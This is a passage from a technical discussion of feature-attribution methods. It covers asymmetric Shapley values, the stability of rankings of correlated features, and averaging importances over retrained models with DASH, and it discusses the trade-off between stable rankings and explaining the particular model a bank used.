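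Asymmetric values escape the impossibility because they break the symmetry between the features. The gene gets credit for its information about the disease state even if the model ignores the gene. When the correlation is above about 0.71, the gene ranks first in every linear model that gives neither variable a negative weight. The ranking is then faithful to the asymmetric values, stable and complete. But its stability comes from the assumed causal order, and putting the disease state first would reverse the ranking for both models. An auditor also cannot use the ranking to determine which of the two variables the model uses.

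This agrees with Caraker and colleagues' extension of the impossibility to conditional Shapley values, which they prove for two features with equal effects and equivalent positions in the causal graph. Their experiments add little support because they used the "interventional" option of the SHAP package, which is a form of marginal averaging. The results also conflict. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two effects, the order flipped 48% of the time in one table and never in another.

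Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, a method that keeps the attribution rule unchanged but trains many models and averages each feature's importance over them. In simulations with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of flipped pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. In theory DASH ties interchangeable features, but averages over a finite number of models are almost never exactly equal, and in this test it ranked all 40 pairs. To get ties, a user needs a further rule, such as Caraker and colleagues' test of whether the difference between two features is statistically significant. Another method in the comparison did not rank features whose confidence intervals overlapped. Its flip rate was 0.2–3.1%, but it left about 18 of the 40 pairs unranked.

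One could average Banzhaf or ESENSC values over retrained models in the same way. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which suits a scientist asking which variables matter. But a bank that rejected an applicant has to explain the decision of the particular model it used, and the average may give most of the credit to a feature that model ignored.
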